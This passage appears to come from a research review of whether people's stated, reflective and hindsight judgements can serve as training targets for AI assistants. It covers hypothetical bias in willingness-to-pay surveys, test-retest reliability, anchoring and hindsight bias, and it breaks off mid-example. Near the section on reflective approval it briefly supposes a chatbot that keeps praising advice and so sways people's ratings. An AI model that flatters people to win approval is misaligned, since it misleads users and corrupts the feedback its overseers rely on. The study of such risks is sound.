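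Comparison is less reliable when the large rescue might fail. Raters then have to multiply the number of birds by the chance of success, and the study of the coastal preserve suggests that people tend to add when they should multiply. Pairwise votes also show which option people prefer more clearly than how strongly they prefer it. If almost everyone prefers 20,000 birds to 2,000, and almost everyone prefers 200,000 to 2,000, the two sets of votes look much the same. An agent that learned its scores from these votes could still misjudge how much risk to accept.

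RLHS already has its judge compare two simulated visits, so a developer could show both rescues in the same way. But a real person who rates the small rescue a month later sees only what happened, like the customer who never learned about the cheaper dishwasher, and may be very pleased that 2,000 birds are alive. To let them compare the two rescues, someone would have to tell them what the large one would probably have achieved, which would still be a prediction.

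## Do people pay what they say they would pay?

Most contingent valuation surveys don't collect the money people say they would pay. Someone can vote for a $60 tax to protect a bay and keep the $60. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when payment is real. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects many researchers' definitions of the term, and most are versions of this one.

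### The standard experiment

To measure the gap, researchers offer the same good to two similar groups. One group says what it would pay, knowing that no money will change hands, and the other group actually pays. In a 1995 study, for example, Ronald Cummings and his colleagues asked members of a church group about an electric juicer. Suppose the first group values the juicer at $20 on average and the second at $10. The bias ratio is then

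stated value / real value = 20 / 10 = 2

A ratio of 1 means no bias. Below 1, people pay more than they said they would.

People who say what they would do and people who deal in real money should answer the same kind of question. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) left out nine studies that mixed two kinds. In one of them, people named the compensation they would want in reply to an open question, but the real figures came from an auction. The stated amounts were more than 25 times as high as the real ones, and nobody can tell how much of that difference came from the auction.

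Results vary between experiments. Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein repeatedly found that people overstated what they would pay for hunting permits, whereas another team found that people bought strawberries much as they had said they would. Murphy and colleagues cite a review in which people overstated what they would pay in 34 of 39 comparisons.

### How large is the gap?

John List and Craig Gallet published an early meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in 2001. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) are larger meta-analyses that came after Murphy and colleagues' analysis. The average for Penn and Hu in this table comes from *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), a summary from Penn and Hu's side.

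| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Average bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | about 130 | 908 | almost 2 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 |

The four samples share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The medians are also much lower than the averages, at 1.35 for Murphy and colleagues and 1.41 for Atozou and colleagues. In a typical comparison, people overstate what they would pay by roughly a third or two-fifths.

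A few very large ratios account for the difference. In an earlier version of their paper, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) report that the ten highest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54, so those ten make up nearly half of the sum being averaged. High ratios can raise an average this much because ratios have no upper limit but can't fall below zero. If one group states four times what it pays and another states a quarter of what it pays, the ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average more than 2 even though the two errors are proportionally equal. Ratios also become very large when the real payment is tiny, and some real payments were only a few cents.

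Researchers in health and other fields get similar results when they weight studies by their precision. Kanya et al. (2019) found that stated values averaged 3.2 times real ones, but the pooled estimate was only 1.79 times. An analyst who divided every survey value by three would therefore overcorrect most of them.

The bias is harder to judge for large amounts. Half of the stated values that Murphy and colleagues collected were below about $7, while the survey after the Deepwater Horizon spill produced a value of at least $153 per household. Their model predicts almost no bias at a stated value of $10, but a ratio of stated to actual value of 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Some of this rise may be arithmetic, because exaggeration increases both the stated value and the ratio. The two would therefore tend to rise together even if the size of the purchase made no difference.

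The real payments aren't a perfect standard either. Wuyang Hu, of Penn and Hu, points out that the participants are still in an experiment and sometimes know someone is watching them. He thinks the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay could be larger in ordinary life.

### Which goods and questions do worst?

List and Gallet found more bias for public goods, such as cleaner rivers, than for things people buy for themselves. This result held up when Murphy and colleagues corrected errors in the data and reran the analysis. List and Gallet also found that people exaggerate the compensation they would need more than the price they would pay, but that result depended on the two extreme values from the auction study. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, later found little sign of bias in most studies of compensation,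 and none in their own experiment with jars of honey.

The result for public goods is less certain than it once seemed. Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis supports it, but a 2017 meta-analysis found the opposite. The medians in Atozou and colleagues' data are almost identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public goods. The type of good probably matters less than what people believe will happen after they answer.

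Question format seems to matter more. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options or voted on a stated price than when they named a figure or bid in an auction. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments, and no great advantage for auctions over votes. Murphy and colleagues suggest that a choice, unlike an open question, makes people think about alternatives.

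Choice experiments have another advantage that matters for AI. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) reviews the few studies that compare choice experiments with real purchases. In those studies, people tended to misstate how much they would pay for the whole product but were fairly accurate about how much more they would pay for an extra feature. For example, someone might exaggerate what a television is worth to them and still be right about how much more they would pay for a larger screen.

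### Remedies

The most common remedy is a warning, which economists call "cheap talk". Before asking for a value, the researcher explains that people often say they would pay more than they really would, and asks respondents not to do this. The researcher can also follow up with a certainty question, asking how sure respondents are that they would pay, and count an unsure yes as a no. Researchers can also try to convince people that their answers will have consequences.

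Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that warnings removed 41 percent of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, while certainty questions removed 99 percent and consequences 95 percent. If people said $100 for something they would really buy for $50, a warning would bring the figure down to about $80, and either of the other two would bring it close to $50.

The problem is probably harder than the two larger effects suggest. Loomis (2014) describes how an analyst can use a certainty scale to lower stated values until they match real contributions. But the analyst has to know the real contributions to choose the right cutoff, and nobody knows them for an Alaskan bay. The evidence on consequences is also fairly limited. In Atozou and colleagues' data, only 17 comparisons included an explicit question about consequences, while 79 used a warning.

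Warnings have a mixed record. Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019), in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, asked Ohio residents about policies to reduce pollution in Lake Erie. People focused more on price in the choices right after a warning, but the effect faded as they made more choices. Honesty priming, which tries to put people in an honest frame of mind without mentioning the bias, didn't work online.

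A warning can lower stated values without making them more accurate. A respondent who hears that other people say yes and then don't pay might conclude that the good is disappointing or that others will dodge the tax, and either belief would lower the stated value even if the respondent wasn't exaggerating. Still, Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings have more effect where the actual bias is larger, which suggests that they do more than make everyone cautious.

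The same doubt applies to oaths, in which people promise to answer honestly. The OECD handbook describes two studies in which an oath lowered stated values, one about sushi made with insects and the other about preserving two British cultural institutions. An oath should lower exaggerated values, but it might also lower accurate ones.

In general, though, the remedies seem to help. Murphy and colleagues looked at nine studies that each measured the bias with and without a remedy. The median ratio was 2.66 without one and 1.18 with one. In Atozou and colleagues' larger sample, the median was 1.58 without a remedy and 1.08 with one.

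### Carson and Groves on incentives

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, asked how a rational, self-interested person would answer a survey. If the answer can't affect anything the person cares about, every answer leaves them equally well off, so economic theory can't predict which one they will give. If the answer might affect a government's decision, the person should give the answer most likely to get the result they want.

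In a later commentary, Carson and Groves (2011) conclude that most experiments on hypothetical bias are irrelevant to real surveys. People in the hypothetical group of a laboratory experiment know that their answers will have no consequences, while people who answer a government survey about an oil spill have good reason to think that theirs might.

Vossler and colleagues set out the argument for a single yes-or-no vote. Let Δp be the amount by which one person's yes raises the chance that the plan goes ahead. Let U₁ be that person's utility with the plan and its tax, and U₀ their utility without either. By voting yes instead of no, they gain on average

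Δp × (U₁ − U₀)

If Δp is above zero, the expected gain from voting yes is positive when the person prefers the plan and negative when they don't. An honest vote is therefore the best choice however small Δp is, provided that the person cares about the outcome, the government can make them pay, and the vote affects only this plan.

For the retired teacher, who values the Alaskan plan at $40 and faces a $30 tax, a yes is worth Δp × $10, where Δp is the chance that her vote decides the matter. If that chance is one in a million, answering honestly is worth a thousandth of a cent to her, and a wish to please the interviewer could easily outweigh it. The theory shows the direction of the incentive, but it is a weaker guide to what people do when the incentive is this small.

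Carson and Groves are more convincing about donations. Suppose the cause is worth $40 to the teacher. She says she would give $60, to encourage the fundraisers, and then gives $20 and hopes that others will pay for the rest. Her bias ratio is 3 because her answer was 50% too high and her payment was 50% too low. Surveys about new products have a related problem, because a yes may encourage a company to launch something that the respondent can later decide not to buy.

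Their argument doesn't explain why people in laboratory studies usually overstate what they would pay. If every answer is equally good for the respondent, overstatement shouldn't be so much more common than understatement. Whatever causes the overstatement could also affect a real survey, at least among people who doubt that anyone will act on the results.

### A field test in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the argument with local people in Quebec, who voted on projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, each with a stated cost. Three groups faced real payments. The first group's rules made it clear that each project would be decided separately. The second group had an equivalent rule that made this less obvious, and the third didn't know how its votes would lead to a decision. A fourth group paid nothing and heard only that the researchers would share their answers with policymakers.

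The three paying groups valued the trees about equally, so people didn't seem to need a precise rule to vote honestly. The fourth group's values were significantly different, but the difference was no longer significant when Vossler and colleagues counted only the people who thought their answers had more than a "weak" chance of influencing policy.

This is good evidence that beliefs about consequences matter, but it doesn't show that creating such a belief would remove the bias. Nobody assigned people to believe that policymakers would listen, and those who believed it may have differed in other ways, such as trusting government more. A smaller sample also makes any remaining difference harder to detect. In theory, even a small chance of influencing policy should have been enough to remove the bias, so the result is better evidence that consequences matter than that the theory is exactly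 right.

### Surveys and real referendums

Referendums offer a more natural comparison because voters know they may have to pay. Carson and Groves say that polls taken close to an election predict referendum results very well on average. They also say that a much smaller number of studies have compared real votes with matching contingent valuation questions, and that these also show close agreement.

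If people routinely doubled their values in surveys, the surveys in these comparisons should have greatly overstated support. The comparisons are probably the best evidence that a well-designed survey vote can work. But a referendum has only one price, so it tests a survey only at that price. A survey could correctly predict that 55 percent of people will accept a $30 tax and still be badly wrong about how many would accept a $400 tax, which heavily affects the estimated average.

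Referendums also tend to concern local matters that voters have heard people argue about for weeks, so they are a poor test of survey answers about a distant bay. Turnout complicates the comparison too. The economist Howard Bowen, whom Carson quotes, suggested in the 1940s that polling a scientific sample might be more accurate than a general vote, unless everyone could be made to vote.

Carson and Groves also cite a large comparison of survey values with values inferred from behaviour. The survey values were slightly lower on average, and Murphy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the two. But the values inferred from behaviour are themselves estimates with a lot of unexplained variation.

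### Telling an AI what you want

People can describe their preferences poorly even when they have good reason to be accurate. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 American adults. Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain payment or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

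Ellis and Huang used two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one the 13 earlier choices and the other the written instructions, and had each predict the new choices. One randomly drawn decision determined the participant's bonus. Because either agent could have made that decision, participants had a financial reason to choose carefully and to write useful instructions.

The agent with the earlier choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the new choices, the agent with the instructions predicted 71 percent, and an agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65 percent. As few as two earlier choices were as useful as everything a participant had written, if they came from the more difficult pairs.

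The problem seems to have been how people wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent using them got 73 percent. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. When one agent was better and they had to pick one to act for them, only 56 percent picked the better one, which isn't significantly different from guessing.

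The experiment shows that even a sincere stated preference can leave out much of what a person's choices reveal, at least when the choice is between lotteries. Both the choices and the instructions had real stakes, so this gap isn't hypothetical bias, and making people's answers consequential wouldn't fix it.

The scoring also treats the later choices as correct. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" and then miscalculates on a hard question. An agent that follows her instructions loses a point. Participants who more often broke the usual rules of consistent choice were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have complicated preferences that are hard to put into words. If some of them were instead making mistakes, an agent that copied their choices would copy the mistakes too, and those participants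 might prefer the agent that followed their instructions.

### Simulated hindsight is hypothetical

An RLHS evaluator who judges advice by a simulated outcome doesn't pay for the television or give up anything else the money would have bought. The hypothetical group in the standard experiment is in a similar position, so simulated hindsight may carry a similar bias. This inference comes from experiments on prices, and nobody has tested it with simulated ratings.

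Suppose the shopper would really pay at most $150 extra for 8K, and the 8K television costs $180 more, so advice to buy it is bad. An evaluator who exaggerated the value of 8K by the median ratio of 1.35 would put it at about $200 and approve the advice. With the median ratio of 1.08 from studies that used a remedy, the evaluator would put it at $162 and correctly object.

The bias would do no harm if both televisions cost the same, or if the only question was whether the chatbot had told the truth about the resolution. RLHS has mostly dealt with cases like these. The finding that people are better at valuing an extra feature than a whole product is also encouraging. The danger is greater when one option, such as an expensive holiday or a job with very long hours, has a vivid benefit and a drawback that the evaluator never feels.

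A language model can't pay for anything, so it is unclear whether hypothetical bias in the usual sense applies to it. The amounts it states could still be too high, as Alexander and Kling's results for clean water suggest. If people in the comparison survey also overstated what they would pay, the models' amounts were even further from what people would actually pay.

Ordinary chatbot ratings have some consequences, because companies may train on them, but the rater doesn't pay for the result. Someone who likes very long, thorough research reports can give them five stars every time while the company pays for the computing. By Carson and Groves's reasoning, these ratings are closer to answers in a survey about donations than to votes on a tax.

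Developers could borrow a method from Ellis and Huang's experiment and tell human evaluators that the agent will make one of the purchases they approve, chosen at random, with money the evaluators would otherwise keep. This would give evaluators a reason to consider the cost. It is practical for televisions but not for moving to another city, where evaluators would still be judging a description.

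A rating collected after real consequences avoids the problem, since the person has paid and knows what they got, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller's rating after the trip may help the next customer. A simulated rating could have stopped the purchase, but only if the evaluator, reading about a night in an airport, gave enough weight to how bad it would be.

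The human study of RLHS can't show how seriously evaluators take such costs, because nobody paid for a television and the hindsight ratings were also hypothetical. The standard experiment would be easy to adapt. One group would read the chatbot's advice and a simulated outcome, while a matched group would follow the same advice with their own money and rate it after using the product. If the first group rated advice that led to expensive purchases higher than the second group did, simulated hindsight would also have a hypothetical bias.

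## Do people give the same answer later, or after more thought?

Someone can answer a survey honestly, expecting to pay, and still answer differently a month later. Anyone who wants an AI to aim for later approval needs to know why. Waiting may help a good deal if people's answers improve as they think, but it gains nothing if second answers differ from first ones only by chance. Economists have asked the same people the same questions again, and have also given people more time, practice or discussion before they answer.

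### Stable averages and unstable people

Suppose 60 out of 100 people vote for a plan to protect a bay. A year later, 20 supporters switch to no and 20 opponents switch to yes. Support is still 60 percent, but 40 people have changed their answers.

*Temporal Reliability of Estimates from Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1995) repeated the Exxon Valdez survey with a new sample more than two years later and found no difference in the split between votes for and against the plan. That offers some reassurance to a court that needs one figure for the whole public. But nobody answered twice, so the comparison could only have detected a change in the total, and many people could have changed their votes in ways that cancelled out.

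Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers agree when they are asked the same question twice. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, measured it by telephoning 172 people in central Germany twice, eleven months apart. Each time, people made the same five choices between three programmes for building wind turbines. One programme cost nothing extra, and the other two limited the turbines' effects in return for a surcharge on the electricity bill. The share of choices going to each programme changed by less than three percentage points between the two calls. Yet individuals repeated their earlier choice only 59 percent of the time, compared with about a third if they had answered at random.

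Liebe and colleagues think this standard is too strict, because someone who switches from one costly programme to the other is still willing to pay for limits on turbines. That is fair, but in their figures a quarter of the choices switched between paying and not paying. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, but people who felt affected by it weren't noticeably less consistent than the rest.

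In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) followed people in Switzerland for two years, asking them about removing chemical traces from rivers and lakes. The table lists their results and the German ones alongside those of three health studies that Liebe and colleagues review.

| Subject | People | Time between surveys | Options per choice | Same choice |
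|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms, Germany | 172 | 11 months | 3 | 59% |
| Water pollution, Switzerland | 131 | 6 months | 3 | 63% |
| Water pollution, Switzerland | 131 | 24 months | 3 | 59% |
| Knee treatment, UK students | up to 585 | 2 weeks | 2 | 86% |
| Social care for older people, UK | 47 | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% |
| Arthritis drugs, Denmark | 145 | 4 months | 2 | 76% |

Random answers match half the time when there are two options, so part of the gap between the health and environmental surveys is arithmetic.

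Brouwer and colleagues also repeated one choice within a single sitting for 250 people, and about 80 percent chose the same option again. The rest changed their answers within minutes, without learning anything new. Agreement was lower after six months, but fell only about four more percentage points over the next year and a half. It should have fallen much further if people's values had been drifting steadily. Most of the inconsistency therefore looks like noise, although people may have repeated themselves within one sitting partly because they remembered their first answer.

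The Swiss averages were less steady than the German ones. Willingness to pay, as calculated from the choices, fell by 25 percent in six months and was still 15 percent below its starting point after two years. When the same people named the most they would pay, the average stayed stable. A researcher's conclusion about whether the Swiss had changed their minds could therefore have depended on which format the researcher used.

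Familiarity with a good doesn't remove the individual variation. In *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) asked 909 regular patients what they would pay to have their teeth scaled and polished, at the start of a dental trial and then every year for three years. The average hardly changed, but individuals' answers varied considerably. The trial also randomly offered patients no treatments, one or two a year. By the end, those offered two valued the treatment only about 5 percent more than at the start.

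For stated amounts like these, researchers often report the correlation between people's first and second answers. In *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method*, Jorgensen (2023) puts most results from methodologically sound studies at 0.50 to 0.70. An earlier review, cited by Liebe and colleagues, found correlations from 0.30 to 0.95 over intervals of two weeks to three years. But a correlation only measures people's relative positions. If everyone's second answer were half their first, the correlation would be perfect even though the average had halved.

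### The ceiling on prediction

Noise in people's answers limits how well an AI can predict them. Suppose a person's answer X is the sum of a stable attitude T and a random error E that is unrelated to it:

X = T + E

Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in attitude:

r = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the errors on two occasions are unrelated and equally large, r is also the correlation between the first answers and the second. A perfect predictor of the attitude would know T exactly but still couldn't know E. Its correlation with people's answers would be

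Cov(T, X) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √r

If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. For Jorgensen's range of 0.50 to 0.70, it is about 0.71 to 0.84.

Suppose an AI's predictions correlate at 0.72 with people's later ratings, which have a reliability of 0.64. If the predictions are unrelated to the errors in those ratings, their correlation with the underlying attitude is 0.72 divided by 0.8 (the square root of the reliability), or 0.9, even though they account for only about half of the variation in the ratings. The AI also predicts the later ratings better than people's own previous ratings would, since the two sets of ratings would correlate at only 0.64.

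Choices have a similar ceiling. The 47 people in the social care survey repeated 82 percent of their choices between two options. Suppose they gave their usual answer with probability q each time. Two answers then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 0.82 when q is 0.9. An AI that always knew the usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time. If some choices were coin tosses and the rest completely fixed, the ceiling would be only 82 percent.

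Asking people several times helps. The average of four answers with unrelated errors has a reliability of about 0.88, which raises the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.94. Repeating the question is practical when people are rating a television, though they would tire of it quickly.

An AI can also exceed the ceiling in a way that isn't useful. Lades, Zawojska and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalies or Expected Behaviors?*, cite a study in which people's willingness to pay for cleaner air depended on how polluted the air was on the day of the survey. An AI that checked the pollution forecast could predict those answers better without knowing any more about how much people value clean air over the long term.

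Switching from surveys to behaviour won't necessarily give a steadier target. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers measures of appetite for risk, estimates an average reliability of 0.61 for self-reports and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. By the same formula, the ceiling for the tasks would be 0.5.

### A night to think

Repeating a question shows how much answers vary when nothing else is changed, while other experiments change the conditions in which people think. In 1992 Dale Whittington and his colleagues reported on a survey about piped water in Nigeria. Some households answered in a single interview. Others heard the description, had a night to think about it and answered the next day, and they offered to pay less.

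In a study published in 2007, Joseph Cook, Whittington and others asked people in Vietnam what they would pay for vaccines against cholera and typhoid. Having a night to reconsider lowered what people said they would pay and led to fewer choices that contradicted each other. The researchers later combined vaccine surveys from four countries and found that extra time lowered average willingness to pay by about 40 percent. People given extra time were more certain of their answers, and most had used it to consult their family.

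Lower values may well be more accurate, since people tend to overstate what they would pay. But the drop could be too large. If people had overstated by 35 percent, the median in Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis, a 40 percent cut would leave their answers about 19 percent below what they would really pay. The reduction in contradictions is better evidence that thinking helps, because researchers can count contradictions without knowing the right price.

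Because of the family discussions, some of the second answers were probably a household's decision rather than one person's more considered view. That may suit a vaccine that the household pays for, but it would be less suitable for rating advice about whether to leave a marriage.

### Practice and discussion

In 2008, Ian Bateman and his colleagues studied how practice affects people's answers. They asked people to value a series of improvements in farm animals' living conditions. For each improvement, people said yes or no to one price and then to a second. At first the two answers implied different values, which is a common problem with follow-up questions, but after several rounds the difference had largely disappeared.

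The repeated surveys show weaker signs of learning. In the German wind-farm survey, the random variation in people's choices was 14 percent lower the second time. In the Swiss survey, people were at first less likely to repeat a choice when the options were similar, but this effect faded over the two years, which Brouwer and colleagues attributed to learning. Practice can also make answers consistent in a less useful way, such as when someone settles on a rule like never paying more than $20 and stops reading the descriptions.

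Group discussion has moved values in both directions. Douglas Macmillan and his colleagues found that people in small groups that met twice, a week apart, placed a much lower value on protecting wild geese in Scotland than people in ordinary interviews did. Jasper Kenter and his colleagues worked with villagers in Solomon Islands, who at first were willing to give up around 30 percent of their household income for the benefits they got from their forests. After a series of group exercises, the villagers refused to trade the most important of these benefits for money at any price offered, so the researchers could no longer estimate their monetary value.

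Economists don't always treat such changes as progress. Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley (2016), in *A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments*, reviewed 107 articles and found that results were sensitive to small changes in the survey in 45 percent of the reliability tests. They count extra deliberation as a reliability test, along with small changes to the background scenario or the options. By that standard, the villagers' changed answers are a sign that the method is unreliable. Someone who wants an AI to follow people's considered views would say that the exercise was meant to change the villagers' minds.

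### Discovered or constructed preferences

The economist Charles Plott argued in the 1990s that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. In his account, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, their answers get closer to what they wanted all along. If Plott is right, an AI should generally wait for the answer people give after they have had that experience.

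The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argue that people often construct a preference while answering a question, rather than discovering one they already had. Their best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one, apparently because a question about price draws their attention to the prize money. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. If people construct preferences this way, more thought won't necessarily reveal which answer is the real one.

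If people with different starting points are discovering the same underlying preference, their answers should converge with experience. If they are constructing a preference, their starting points may have a lasting effect on their answers.

### Arbitrary anchors

In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students several goods, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, with a real chance of having to buy. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16.

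The students still ranked the goods sensibly. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, for instance, whatever their number. Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness". Each student's answers fit together, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal that the whole set was too high or too low. The language models that valued clean water at several times the human level likewise passed their consistency tests.

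In another of their experiments, people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, after considering either a low or a high figure. They then bid against each other in groups over several rounds. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with the high figure still settled on higher prices.

Later attempts to repeat these results have found much smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods in 2012, and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments in 2014 and found an effect about half the original size, which could be due to chance. Other researchers did find an effect, and a 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate average effect. The keyboard result is therefore a poor guide to how much a meaningless number usually changes people's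 answers.

The weaker replications remove the most extreme evidence for constructed preferences, but the reversals with bets have replicated much better. The effect of starting prices in surveys is more ambiguous evidence, because people may take a price in a government survey as a hint about the real cost, while a social security number offers no such hint. Bateman and his colleagues designed their animal welfare survey partly to test these theories, and concluded that learning explained the answers better than arbitrary anchors did.

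Plott's view that practice leads people to values they already held seems more plausible for things they can try, like a television, than for a bay in Alaska. Nobody gets much feedback on whether $50 was the right amount to offer for the bay.

### Asking about kidneys again

AI researchers have found similar instability in the moral judgements they collect for training. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people kidney dilemmas like those of Keswani and colleagues in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies had 52 participants. People departed from their usual answer at most 1 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, but 12 to 14 percent of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answers throughout.

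An AI that knew everyone's usual answer would therefore still be wrong about one time in eight on the controversial pairs. More training data wouldn't help unless it let the AI predict when a person would depart from their usual answer.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the deviations. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one of the pairs). Answers varied most when the two patients were almost equal by the person's own apparent priorities. In those cases, an AI that picks the less usual answer goes only slightly against the person's values, although the choice still matters a great deal to the patients.

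In the larger follow-up, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate AI model on each participant's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because noise in people's choices limits how accurately any model can predict them. But for the least stable group, errors also grew as more questions passed after training, clearly in three of four tests and marginally in the fourth. Constant noise wouldn't cause that increase, so the way these people chose was probably changing.

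Developers can give recent choices more weight if people's values are changing, or use training methods that tolerate noise if they aren't. But the choices alone don't show which is happening.

A developer may learn more from people's reasons. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds, as they reasoned, about whether some feature of a patient was relevant. When the interviewer asked them why, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant.

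These changes look much more like reflection than noise, because people revised their answers after noticing something that mattered to them. But the interviewer's question prompted at least some of the changes, and a different question might have prompted different ones. A second interview a few weeks later would show whether the new views lasted.

### Using reflective approval as a target

The evidence supports a fairly modest use of reflection. Extra time and practice can remove contradictions that people would probably recognise as mistakes, such as accepting a vaccine at $10 but refusing the same one at $5. This suggests that a rating given the next morning will often be better than one given at the end of a chat, especially if the person has had time to consider the cost. However, none of these experiments involved ratings of AI advice, and people also make errors when they remember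 an experience.

The evidence gives much less support to the long reflection that some accounts of idealised endorsement require. People in these experiments had a night to think, or a week between meetings, and the two group studies found that values moved in opposite directions. This gives at least some empirical basis to the philosophical worry that people might reach different conclusions by reflecting in different but reasonable ways. None of the experiments shows that people who reflect for long enough will reach the same verdict wherever they start.

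A developer could test this more directly by giving several hundred people the same advice about changing jobs. One group would first read the case for following the advice, and another would read the case against. Both would then get the same full set of information and a week to think before rating the advice. A third group would rate it twice without the arguments or added information, to show how much ratings vary anyway.

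If the first two groups' ratings converged, that would be some evidence that the starting point hadn't decided the result, and their shared rating would be a more credible training target. If the gap persisted, as it did between the groups bidding to hear noises, training on later ratings would partly teach the AI whichever starting point its designers had chosen. The ratings could also converge for a bad reason, such as both groups spending the week talking to a chatbot that kept praising the advice.

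## Are people good judges of what has already happened to them?

Someone who has lived in a new city for a year knows how they get on with the neighbours and how much the winters bother them. They couldn't have worked this out beforehand, and this knowledge is the main reason to trust a later judgment over an earlier one. But the later judgment relies on memory, and by then the person has usually got used to whatever happened.

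### How people expect to feel

Psychologists call a prediction about one's own feelings an affective forecast. The best-known finding about these forecasts is the impact bias, in which people expect events to affect their feelings more strongly and for longer than they do. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* lists break-ups, elections, football results and Christmas among the events for which researchers have found this bias. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives two reasons for it. People concentrate on the most obvious part of an event, so someone looking forward to a beach holiday pictures the sunset but not the sunburn. They also fail to anticipate how quickly they will adapt.

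The size of the bias is in dispute. Linda Levine and her colleagues blame much of it on the questionnaires, according to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. Suppose a student predicts that her happiness a month after a break-up will be 3 out of 7. A month after the break-up, a researcher asks how she feels in general, and she says 5. She may have overestimated her misery. Or she may have been thinking about the break-up when she made the prediction and about a good week at work when she gave the second answer. If the researcher had asked how she felt *about the break-up*, she might have said 3. Other studies have found forecasts that were accurate or too mild, according to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024).

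The case for hindsight holds despite this dispute, because it only requires that forecasts contain mistakes and that experience corrects them. But a hindsight survey would have the same wording problem if it asked the shopper how satisfied they were in general.

### Remembering what they expected

Hindsight bias means that knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how things looked beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff gave the classic demonstration in 1975. People read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and some were also told how it had supposedly ended. Those who were told an ending judged it to have been more likely than the others did.

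Later researchers have split hindsight bias into parts, which don't always change in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people recorded their expectations, learned the outcome and then tried to recall what they had expected. Their memories shifted towards the outcome by an average of 7.2 points, but they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before learning it.

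The memory error seems hard to train away. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) reports that after 399 people did a task, their memories of how confident they had been beforehand shifted toward how well they had done. The effect was modest (d = 0.36), and training people to judge their own abilities didn't significantly reduce it. The easy solution is to write expectations down in advance. A shop that wants to know whether a television was better than expected should ask the customer what they expect before it arrives.

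Judgements of foreseeability are a bigger problem for anyone training an AI. Suppose an assistant recommends a flight with a tight connection. It saves $100, with a 5 percent chance of a missed connection that costs $1,000. On average the traveller gains

100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $50

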